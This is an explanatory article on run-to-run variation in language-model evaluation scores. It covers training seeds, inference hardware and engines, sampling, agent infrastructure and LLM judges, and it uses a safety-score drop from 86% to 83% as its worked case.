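Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks on new datasets before they thought of changing the seed. To test its effect, they trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. The training data was roughly 60,000 Greek examples with worked reasoning. Between runs they changed only the seed, which set the adapters' starting values and the order of the data. The test had 1,000 questions on mathematics, common sense and logic. The model always chose the most probable next token, so sampling added nothing to the spread in scores.

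| Seed | Mean score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

When the same recipe is trained again, the scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The largest effect Kirouane and Petrocheilos had interpreted was 6.3 points, and this extra check overturned five conclusions they had already written down. One of their ideas was to keep only the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning. A model trained on those examples scored 69.5, and a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 69.0.

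Nearly all of the drop came from the logic questions. If the three subjects count equally, the 20.6-point fall in logic accounts for about 6.9 of the 7.5 points between seeds 42 and 43. Each logic question asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the score averages the share of correct answers in the three classes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that one change of seed cut the share of true statements labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model began to answer "unknown" instead, while the other two classes stayed about the same. That fall alone would lower the logic score by about 22 points, close to the fall in the table. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret it as a change in the model's default answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability.

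The weak run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, so some of its lower score may reflect format. Other behaviour hardly changed across the three runs, which all reasoned in Greek and had typical reasoning lengths between 132 and 152 words. The language measure was already at its maximum, so its stability is less informative than that of length, which had room to change. A team that tracked only language and length would have missed the problem.

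With enough runs, researchers can establish an effect smaller than the seed range. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 15 separately trained models. The six trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, and the nine that had a second training phase with ordinary conversations mixed in averaged 66.7. A permutation test, which reshuffles the group labels to see how often chance alone produces a gap that large, gave a p-value of 0.0008. But the models were trained on several versions of the dataset. When the test reshuffled labels only within each version, the p-value was 0.125, and with so few possible shuffles it could not have fallen below 0.0625. The effect is plausible, but a planned comparison with dataset versions balanced between the groups would be more convincing.

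### Why a collapse differs from ordinary spread

Two runs scored near 76 and one near 69. This looks more like two separate outcomes than scatter around a mean, with each run either working or partly failing. If that is right and a third of runs lose 7.5 points, a team comparing one old run with one new run will see a gap of about 7.5 points 44% of the time (2 × ⅓ × ⅔) and almost no gap otherwise. Ordinary scatter with a similar standard deviation would often produce gaps of two to five points.

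A three-point drop is therefore unremarkable if the scores show ordinary scatter. If runs either work or collapse, the drop is too small to be a collapse and too large to be the usual difference between healthy runs, so the team should look for another cause. This argument assumes that healthy runs are usually as close together as seeds 42 and 44 were, which two runs can't establish.

A refactor could also make collapses more common while leaving successful runs as good as before. If the collapse rate rose from one run in ten to three in ten, the average score would fall by 1.5 points, but 70% of new runs would look fine. This fault is easy to miss in a small pilot, because at a collapse rate of one in ten, three runs contain no collapse 73% of the time. Even one collapse in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

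A standard deviation alone can't distinguish the two patterns. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On one version of RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, mean accuracy was 69.6% and the standard deviation was 18.2 points. Three runs at about 84.5% and two at about 47%, roughly the score from guessing on a two-way question, would give those figures. On QQP, a much larger task about duplicate questions, the standard deviation was 0.07 points. Teams should keep the individual scores so they can see whether any runs collapsed.

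### How far do safety scores move?

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, without safety-related questions. They trained five LoRA adapters with different seeds for each model-dataset pair and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Their harmfulness score is the share of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts on which the judge found that the model gave substantial help.

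The widest gap, from 0.73 to 0.82, is between the lowest and highest of the five Llama models after four passes through Dolly. The models answered at temperature 0.7, so some of this gap comes from random generation. At a score of about 0.78, random generation can add a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points over 440 prompts, and five draws with that much noise typically span 4.6 points. Nine points is more than generation alone would usually produce, but it is also the most extreme of 20 cases (four pairs, five passes each). With the maximum generation noise, a gap that wide would occur in about one case in 100, so the chance of at least one among 20 could approach one in five. The actual noise is probably smaller, since a model answers many prompts the same way every time. The five seeds also gave somewhat different scores at temperature 0. The nine-point gap is best read as an upper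 extreme, not a typical effect of the seed.

When Fraser and colleagues repeated the test without retraining, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for their starting models. A team therefore can't assume that the generation noise it measures on its starting model will be the same after training.

The main finding held despite the noise: fine-tuning on harmless data raised harmfulness in every case. Smaller effects were less reliable. Llama's average harmfulness was higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped heavily, so a researcher who trained only one model per dataset might have concluded the opposite.

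The main experiment of Chang and colleagues is closer to the running case than these experiments are, because it studied training meant to create safety rather than ordinary fine-tuning that erodes it. They started from 75 base models, three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They put every base model through the same SFT and DPO twice, with safety examples in the SFT data, and changed only the order of the examples. Across the 150 resulting models, the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the alignment training for the remaining 19%, with an interval from 11% to 37%.

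A team that refactors its alignment code normally starts both arms from the same base checkpoint, so only the last of those shares affects its comparison. Chang and colleagues report that a single model's rate typically lies 3.44 points from the average for its pretraining data, counting variation from both the pretraining run and the alignment seed. Splitting that variance 32 to 19 between the pretraining run and the alignment seed gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for the seed, very close to the 2 points in the worked example. This estimate is approximate because the shares are corrected for the judge's errors but the 3.44-point figure is not. With a standard deviation of 2.1 points, two runs of identical code would differ by at least three points about 31% of the time.

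*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) found variation of a similar size. It trained models on a series of tasks with three seeds and measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded. With plain fine-tuning, this share was 75.3% for a Mistral model (standard deviation 1.3 points) and 41.0% for a Llama model (standard deviation 2.5 points). Across all the training objectives, the standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points.

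The choice of safety measure matters too. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. They ran three recipes with two seeds and compared the scores after each of 12 passes through the data. These were the largest differences between seeds:

| Measure | Largest difference |
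|---|---|
| Unsafe answers on general safety tests | 2.3 points |
| Refusals of harmful political prompts | 4.1 points |
| Refusals of harmless political prompts | 6.5 points |
| Refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest | 8.0 points |

The last row covers the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which look dangerous but are harmless, so a change of eight points is 20 prompts. The test's small size can't fully explain the change, because scores on the harmless political prompts moved by 6.5 points with 1,539 items. These are the largest differences among 35 comparisons per measure, so a typical difference is smaller. Still, they suggest that a team should require more evidence before blaming new code for a rise in wrongful refusals than for an equally large rise in unsafe answers.

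How much a score varies also depends on the score itself. After the last pass, one of López-Ávila and colleagues' recipes gave unsafe answers 20.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across the two seeds. Another gave them 0.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. A model that almost never fails has little room to vary, so a team with an 83% pass rate would greatly underestimate the noise in its own score if it used the spread from a nearly perfect model.

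Many studies repeat their runs without publishing the spread of scores. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, used three seeds for most experiments and reported the means. A mean of three runs is a better estimate than a single run, but without the spread, another team can't judge whether a later drop is unusual.

### Do some training methods vary less than others?

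If one stage of a recipe produced most of the variation, a team could concentrate its repeats there. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three base models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and mixed the two parties' answers in 11 proportions. The score is the share of answers that match the Democratic majority view, out of all answers that match either party's majority view.

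Liu and colleagues repeated five sequences of training stages with three seeds, rerunning every stage each time. For each proportion they calculated the standard deviation across seeds, and then combined the 11 results as a root mean square. In percentage points, the results were:

| Sequence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
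| SFT, GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

SFT followed by DPO varied less than SFT alone on all three models and was the most stable sequence on Llama and OLMo. On Qwen, the sequence that ended with GRPO and then DPO varied even less. But that sequence was the least stable on Llama and OLMo, so ending with DPO does not guarantee stable results.

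GRPO after SFT had a large spread on Qwen and OLMo but not on Llama. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's sampling of its own answers adds randomness. That fits how GRPO works but doesn't explain the Llama result. Estimates from three seeds are also imprecise. Even if all 11 proportions counted as independent evidence, a figure of 2.3 would be consistent with a true value between about 1.8 and 3.3. The difference between 2.3 and 6.4 is therefore hard to dismiss as noise, unlike the difference between 1.8 and 2.3 on Qwen.

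Ma and colleagues used five seeds per method to train Qwen2.5-3B models that answer questions with the help of a search engine. Accuracy averaged over seven tests had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.8 points for each of two RL methods and 0.7 for a method based on supervised training. They consider this consistent with a general belief that supervised training varies less. The supervised method had the lowest or joint lowest spread on every test, but the same five checkpoints took all seven tests, so the seven results are not independent. With five seeds, a standard deviation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.3, so a difference of 0.1 is meaningless. The methods also used different training data and started from different versions of the model.

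The choice of test made a much clearer difference. Standard deviations were 0.6 to 1.0 points on the three tests whose questions need only one search, 0.9 to 1.5 on three whose questions need several, and 2.2 to 2.8 on Bamboogle, which also needs several searches but has only 125 questions. Neither study justifies a rule that RL needs more repeats than supervised training, and the ranking of methods in Liu and colleagues' results changes from one model to the next.

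### Equal scores, different answers

Two runs can reach the same score while passing different items. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the five models trained by Zhou and colleagues averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. But on average, two of these models gave the same answer to only 94.8% of the questions. The other 5.2% are flips, items that one model passes and the other fails. Each model in a pair passed almost the same number of the flipped items, so the flips nearly cancelled out in the total score.

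At that rate, two runs of identical code would differ on about 26 of the 500 safety prompts in the running case. Even with no regression, the new checkpoint would fail about 13 prompts that the old one had passed. A list of these failures can help an engineer diagnose a regression, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

Safety behaviour may be steadier than this from prompt to prompt. When Chang and colleagues changed only the alignment seed, the models' refusal rates on individual requests correlated at 0.984 on average. A new seed somewhat changed how often a model refused overall, but hardly changed which requests were hardest for it. The correlation is based on 20 answers per request and corrected for sampling noise. A team that samples one answer per prompt will see more flips, because random sampling also changes the answers.

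Researchers knew much of this before chat models existed. Zhou and colleagues credit Dodge and colleagues (2020) and Mosbach and colleagues (2021), among others, with finding that BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, were particularly sensitive to the fine-tuning seed. Practice was slow to change. By Zhou and colleagues' account, *We need to talk about random seeds* reviewed 85 papers, found risky use of seeds in more than half, and counted 24 that relied on one fixed seed. Chang and colleagues cite Summers and Dinneen (2021) and several later studies showing that runs diverge even with every seed fixed, because of nondeterministic kernels or one tiny change early in training. Their own repeated pretraining runs confirm this. In earlier families of BERT models, a new fine-tuning seed changed individual predictions more than a new pretraining seed did, but in Chang and colleagues'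 models the pretraining run mattered far more. The two results may both be right, because the older models classified text and the newer ones decide whether to refuse.

### How far these figures transfer

Nearly all of these models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger Greek model uses only about 4 billion at a time. Most of the studies trained adapters rather than all the weights, and they used two to five seeds. None repeated a complete recipe at the scale of a commercial model, mainly because of the cost. Chang and colleagues mention a project that pretrained ten 7B models from different starting weights, at about 15,000 GPU-hours each.

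It isn't clear whether larger models would vary more or less. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's model sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, and they leave open whether this design amplifies differences between seeds. They also warn that their 7.7-point range comes from a single configuration, and that applying it to other models is an assumption. Their standard deviation of 4.4 points is based on only three runs, so its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7.

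In the running case, how the team should interpret the drop from 86% to 83% depends heavily on which published figure for run-to-run variation it uses. The lowest standard deviation in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* is 0.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same code would almost never differ by three points, so the drop would be strong evidence of a regression or a changed measurement. With the 4.4 points from the Greek study, two runs would differ by at least three points 63% of the time. Published figures can help a team plan its experiments, but it needs repeated runs of its own recipe to know how much its scores vary.

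## How much do scores change when the same model is run again on different hardware or software?

In the running example, the 86% score is months old, while the 83% came from the team's current hardware and software. If the team evaluated the old checkpoint again today, the score might not be 86%, even though the weights are the same. In published experiments with fixed weights, changing the hardware or inference software sometimes left the score unchanged and sometimes moved it by more than 17 points.

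### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The same weights and prompt often give different answers from run to run, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and the answers should be identical.

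Scores change because of the same order-dependent rounding that makes training runs with the same seed diverge. Many teams run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next value after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. In 32-bit arithmetic both orders give the same result.

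The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. An inference engine, the software that runs a trained model, processes many requests together in a batch to make better use of the GPU. Each GPU core can do whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but this would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the engine then splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. The calculations for the same prompt can therefore be rounded differently depending on how many other requests arrived at the same time.

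Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* names this as the main reason that model servers give varying answers at temperature zero. The unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish, a common alternative explanation, rarely affects the result, because the calculations that produce an answer rarely use operations that depend on that order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, for example, gives the same bits every time.

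A rounding difference usually has no effect, because the most probable token is well ahead of the second. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run. On another run, after exactly the same text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers continued with different words. Because each later token depends on all the earlier ones, the rest of the answers can differ completely.

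Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The lab then replaced the engine's kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size. Attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens, needs more care because an ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 to use four cores, but into a different number of pieces under a different load. The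 batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size instead. If the size is 256 tokens, for example, the pieces are 256, 256, 256 and 232 under any load.

Deterministic inference is slower. On a test with 1,000 short requests to an 8B model, the standard engine took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

### GPU type, GPU count and batch size

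Yuan and colleagues measured how much these rounding differences change scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of maths and coding problems at temperature zero. They ran each model in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. The first two models write long reasoning before they answer.

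| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract understates the top figure by describing it as "up to 9% variation". The standard deviation is 9.15 points, so the best and worst of the 12 configurations must be more than 17 points apart. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems like the safety test in the running case, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

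Reasoning models vary more because their answers are long and often contain near-ties between candidate next tokens. For the first model in the table, the length of the answer to a given AIME problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across configurations.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation on AIME'24 fell to zero for all four models. On MATH500, the text of the answers differed between configurations for 2% to 9% of problems in 32-bit, compared with 78% to 100% in bfloat16. Full 32-bit inference takes about twice as much memory and time as bfloat16, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference and is nearly as consistent.

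The MATH500 figures also show that most changes in wording don't affect whether an answer is marked correct. Llama's text differed on 78% of problems, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one point. If the safety test behaved like MATH500, changing the configuration would produce a gap of three points or more about 1% to 2% of the time for the two ordinary models, and 4% to 18% of the time for the two reasoning models. This is only a rough guide, because refusing a request differs from solving a maths problem. Still, a different GPU or batch size is unlikely to explain the whole drop unless the model reasons at length.

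### Six ways to run one set of weights

Changing the engine can change scores much more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular engines with a reference, the widely used Hugging Face transformers library. They tested five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Everything else stayed the same: the weights, the 16-bit precision, the chat template, a single H100 GPU, temperature zero and a batch size of one. They ran every combination with twelve seeds.

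The largest gap came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model that also varied most in Yuan and colleagues' study. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Engine | GSM8K (maths), H100 | GSM8K, L40 | GPQA (science), H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 | 78.01 | 33.33 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 78.24 | 31.82 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 78.92 | 31.31 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 78.54 | 33.84 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 73.31 | 35.86 |
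| Ollama | 61.87 | 61.71 | 27.27 |

The best and worst engines differed by 16.6 points on GSM8K. Switching to an L40 GPU changed no engine's score by more than 0.7 points, so the software mattered far more than the hardware here.

In five of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, however, all six engines scored within half a point of each other, and for Qwen3 30B on GSM8K they were within 0.09 points. The median gap between the best and worst engines was 3.3 points, so two engines picked at random would usually differ by less.

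Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps to default settings. Ollama added an extra beginning-of-text marker, even in the mode that should leave the prompt unchanged. Removing it raised the distilled model's GSM8K score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. This suits worked maths poorly, because solutions have to repeat the same numbers. Switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. LMDeploy added the same kind of marker for this model, and removing it raised the score by 4.7 points. The marker problem didn't affect Qwen3 4B, because its chat template doesn't use one.

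The four engines without these faults scored within 0.23 points of each other on GSM8K. On GPQA they were up to 2.5 points apart, which is five of its 198 questions. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences that remain after the defaults match to optimisations that change rounding, such as reusing stored calculations for the start of a prompt. None of these optimisations consistently raised or lowered scores. When two tokens tied exactly, LMDeploy picked whichever one its parallel code reached first. Making it break ties as the reference does lowered its GPQA score by 3.5 points, to about the level of the other engines.

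Safety scores can shift in the same way. On JailbreakBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful help, the share of attacks that succeeded against the distilled model differed by 8.9 points between engines. About half the attacks succeeded against this model, so its score could vary far more than that of Llama 3.1 8B, against which nearly all the attacks failed on every engine. In the running case, an engine upgrade between the two measurements could therefore explain the whole drop from 86% to 83%, particularly if the upgrade changed a default.

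A team can't check this if it didn't record which engine it used, and many didn't. Pape and colleagues looked at 9,018 conference papers that ran open models locally. Of the 2,257 that released no code, only 36% named the engine.

### A fixed shift survives averaging

Every score in the table above was the same for all twelve seeds. Ollama gave 61.87% every time, and transformers gave 78.47%. Scores did vary between seeds elsewhere, mostly in the two larger models. One of them had a standard deviation of 2.6 points on GPQA with vLLM, even at a batch size of one, so varying batch sizes can't be the only source of randomness. But a team that tested most of these engines by running them repeatedly would find no noise, and could easily conclude that its measurement was sound.

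Suppose an evaluation stack shifts a checkpoint's score by a fixed amount b, and generation adds random noise with standard deviation σ. The average of m repeats is

Ȳ = μ + b + ε̄

where μ is the score without the shift and ε̄ is the average noise, with standard deviation σ/√m. Repeating the evaluation shrinks ε̄ and leaves b as it was. If a new engine costs two points and σ is one point, a single run of the old checkpoint will score about 84%, give or take one. The average of 25 runs will be 84% give or take 0.2. The extra runs make the team more confident in a number that is still two points too low.

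Some fixed shifts shrink with more prompts. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 256 maths questions and changed only the attention kernels inside one engine. The text of the answer changed on 55% of the questions, compared with less than 1% when the run was repeated with the same kernels. Accuracy was 90.2% with one set of kernels and 92.6% with the other, a net difference of six questions. The first set might well have scored higher on another 256 questions, since rounding differences don't consistently raise or lower accuracy. If such a change affects whether the answer is marked correct on 5% of prompts, with gains and losses equally likely, the score moves by about one point on a test of 500 prompts and half a point on a test of 2,000.

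Adding more prompts doesn't average out the effect of a changed default either, because the change shifts the scores on most prompts in the same direction. In one of Verma's examples, lowering the limit on answer length from 512 to 256 tokens reduced the same model's maths score from 92.0% to 51.6%, because 59% of the answers stopped before they were finished.

Evaluating both checkpoints on the same stack removes most of a fixed shift, because b then affects both scores. Shifts caused by defaults cancel well, since two checkpoints from one recipe share a chat template and tend to write in a similar way. Rounding effects cancel less completely because they depend on where each checkpoint has near-ties.

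### Sampling above temperature zero

Most people use models at temperatures above zero, and many evaluations do the same, which adds deliberate randomness. If prompt i passes with probability pᵢ when the model answers it afresh, the variance of the pass rate over n prompts is

(1/n²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The amount of noise in the score depends on how many prompts are borderline. A prompt adds the most noise when it passes half the time and none when it always passes or always fails.

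*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters gave answers with different safety labels when the same prompt was repeated. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Between 5% and 12% of prompts got more than one label across the five tries at temperature zero, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.0. Some of this variation came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to the same text.

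When Llama 3.1 8B answered the same prompt repeatedly, an average of 98.5% of its answers shared the most common label at temperature zero, and 92.6% did at temperature 1.0. On a test of 500 prompts, that would give the refusal rate a standard deviation of roughly half a percentage point at temperature zero and one point at 1.0. At temperature 1.0, two evaluations of the same checkpoint would differ by three points or more about one time in 20.

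The amount of noise also depends on the mix of prompts. In Larsen's more detailed analysis of the Llama model, 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Scores on a safety test made up mostly of clear-cut requests will therefore vary much less between runs than scores on a test about grey areas with the same number of prompts.

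Hardware can still affect scores when answers are sampled. Yuan and colleagues also ran their models at temperature 0.7 and compared average accuracy across six combinations of batch size and GPU count. With four tries per problem, the standard deviation on MATH500 was 0.3 to 0.6 points in bfloat16, and 32-bit arithmetic reduced it for every model. On AIME'24 the higher precision didn't reliably reduce it, probably because sampling noise on 30 problems was larger than any effect of rounding.

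### Agents and the machines they work on

An agent repeatedly writes a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, so an early difference can change everything it sees afterwards. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They tested three models with two agent programs at two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times on the whole benchmark.

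The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

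These figures don't show that agent scores are far noisier than ordinary ones. For an agent that solves 31% of 500 tasks, independent attempts can't produce a standard deviation above 2.1 points, and the observed standard deviation was 1.0. Early divergence changes which tasks the agent solves much more than how many it solves.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread in any combination, and it changed what the test measured. With the same agent program, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A team that switches to temperature zero for stability may therefore be testing the model at a setting nobody uses.

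An agent's score also depends on how much memory and processing power it has to work with. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six different resource allowances. The score was six points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Under the strictest limits, the system killed a container (the isolated environment in which the agent works) as soon as it exceeded its allowance, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks, compared with 0.5% when there were no limits.

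Raising resources to about three times the recommended level reduced the errors but hardly changed the score, because most of the killed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could install large packages and use methods that need more memory, which made the test easier. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the configurations are known to match. It has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but has not measured the effect.

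This kind of shift could mislead a safety team into thinking a model has become more or less safe. If an agent has to complete a harmful task to fail a test, a container crash halfway through looks like a pass. More generous limits could then lower the safety score of an unchanged model.

Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and they now number versions by what a change requires. A change to the agent's environment requires rerunning every model, a change to the grading requires regrading the saved results, and a change to the documentation leaves old scores valid. A team could label changes to its own evaluation stack the same way to know whether the old 86% still counts.

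### What deterministic inference offers

A team could use batch-invariant kernels to make every run identical, but they slow inference, though less than the first version did. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for a deterministic mode in the SGLang engine. The slowdown can be larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed determinism forced its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) avoids special kernels by controlling the shape of the batches, and its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant inference. For a test of 500 prompts, the extra time any of these methods takes is trivial compared with the time needed to retrain a model.

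Deterministic inference makes comparisons exact. If the same checkpoint gives different answers before and after a library upgrade, the upgrade changed the calculation, and no statistics are needed to show it. SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature zero, because each request can include its own seed, which fixes the random choices.

In reinforcement learning, the inference engine is also part of the training recipe, because it generates the answers that the model learns from. Its rounding normally differs from that of the training code, so the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8B model without correcting for this mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab reweighted the answers to compensate, and also when it made the two calculations identical to the last bit. An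 engine upgrade can therefore damage the trained model even if the training code stays the same.

LMSYS trained Qwen3-8B twice in slime, an RL framework, using deterministic inference and deterministic training settings, and the two runs produced identical curves. This allows a strict test of refactors that are supposed to do exactly the same arithmetic, since a short run of the new code with the same seed should match the old one step for step. Many refactors can't be tested this way, because a faster kernel or a new way of splitting work between GPUs changes the rounding without being wrong. The 2025 version also supported only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and guaranteed identical results only when it split a model across at most two GPUs.

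In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to deterministic evaluation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, but a deterministic run at temperature zero shows only one, so it can miss rare unsafe answers. Suppose that 100 of the 500 safety prompts each draw an unsafe answer 5% of the time, and that a refactor doubles this to 10%. With sampling, the expected number of failures on these prompts rises from five to ten. At temperature zero, the model may refuse all 100 both before and after the refactor, leaving the score unchanged.

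Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and regression testing. They object mainly to using a single answer at temperature zero. A team can address much of this objection by sampling several answers per prompt and recording the seeds. The team can then see some of the variation between answers and still reproduce any one of them.

Variation between seeds is harder to measure in training, because each additional seed requires another run of the recipe. Two identical runs have a spread of zero, but that doesn't show what score another seed would give. If the Greek reasoning recipe had been fully deterministic, rerunning it with one of its good seeds would never have revealed the weak one.

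## How much of the score depends on the judge?

Even if the team runs the old and new checkpoints on the same machine with the same engine, the scores depend on the judge. The team can measure how much by grading the saved answers again.

A judge can change a score in four ways. One is inconsistency, which means giving different verdicts on identical input. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had Qwen3-32B compare the same pairs of chatbot conversations three times. The model gave the same verdict all three times for only 61.3% of the pairs.

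Judges also differ in severity, or how strict they are on average. Zhu and colleagues had five models grade answers from Llama 3.3 70B on a ten-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash gave an average grade of 8.58, and GPT-5.2 gave 6.90.

Judges can also disagree about particular items even if they are equally strict overall. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models which of two answers was better on each of 29 tasks. Each model voted 50 times per task so that its inconsistency would mostly average out, but the models' majority votes still differed on seven tasks.

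The last is drift, where the judge changes over time, for example because a provider updates a hosted model or somebody edits the judge's prompt. Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may have happened by chance, since each majority came from 20 votes and some were nearly tied.

### Grading the same answers again

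Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each on two tasks. In SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary agrees with its source. In MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, it picks the better of two chatbots or declares a tie. They measured each judge's agreement with itself by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8.

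| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Raw agreement would be much higher than this, especially on a safety test where most answers pass. If a judge passed 86% of answers at random, two rounds of grading would agree 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Alpha corrects for this chance agreement, so a judge with the same pass rate that gives the same verdict in both rounds on 90% of answers has an alpha of only about 0.58.

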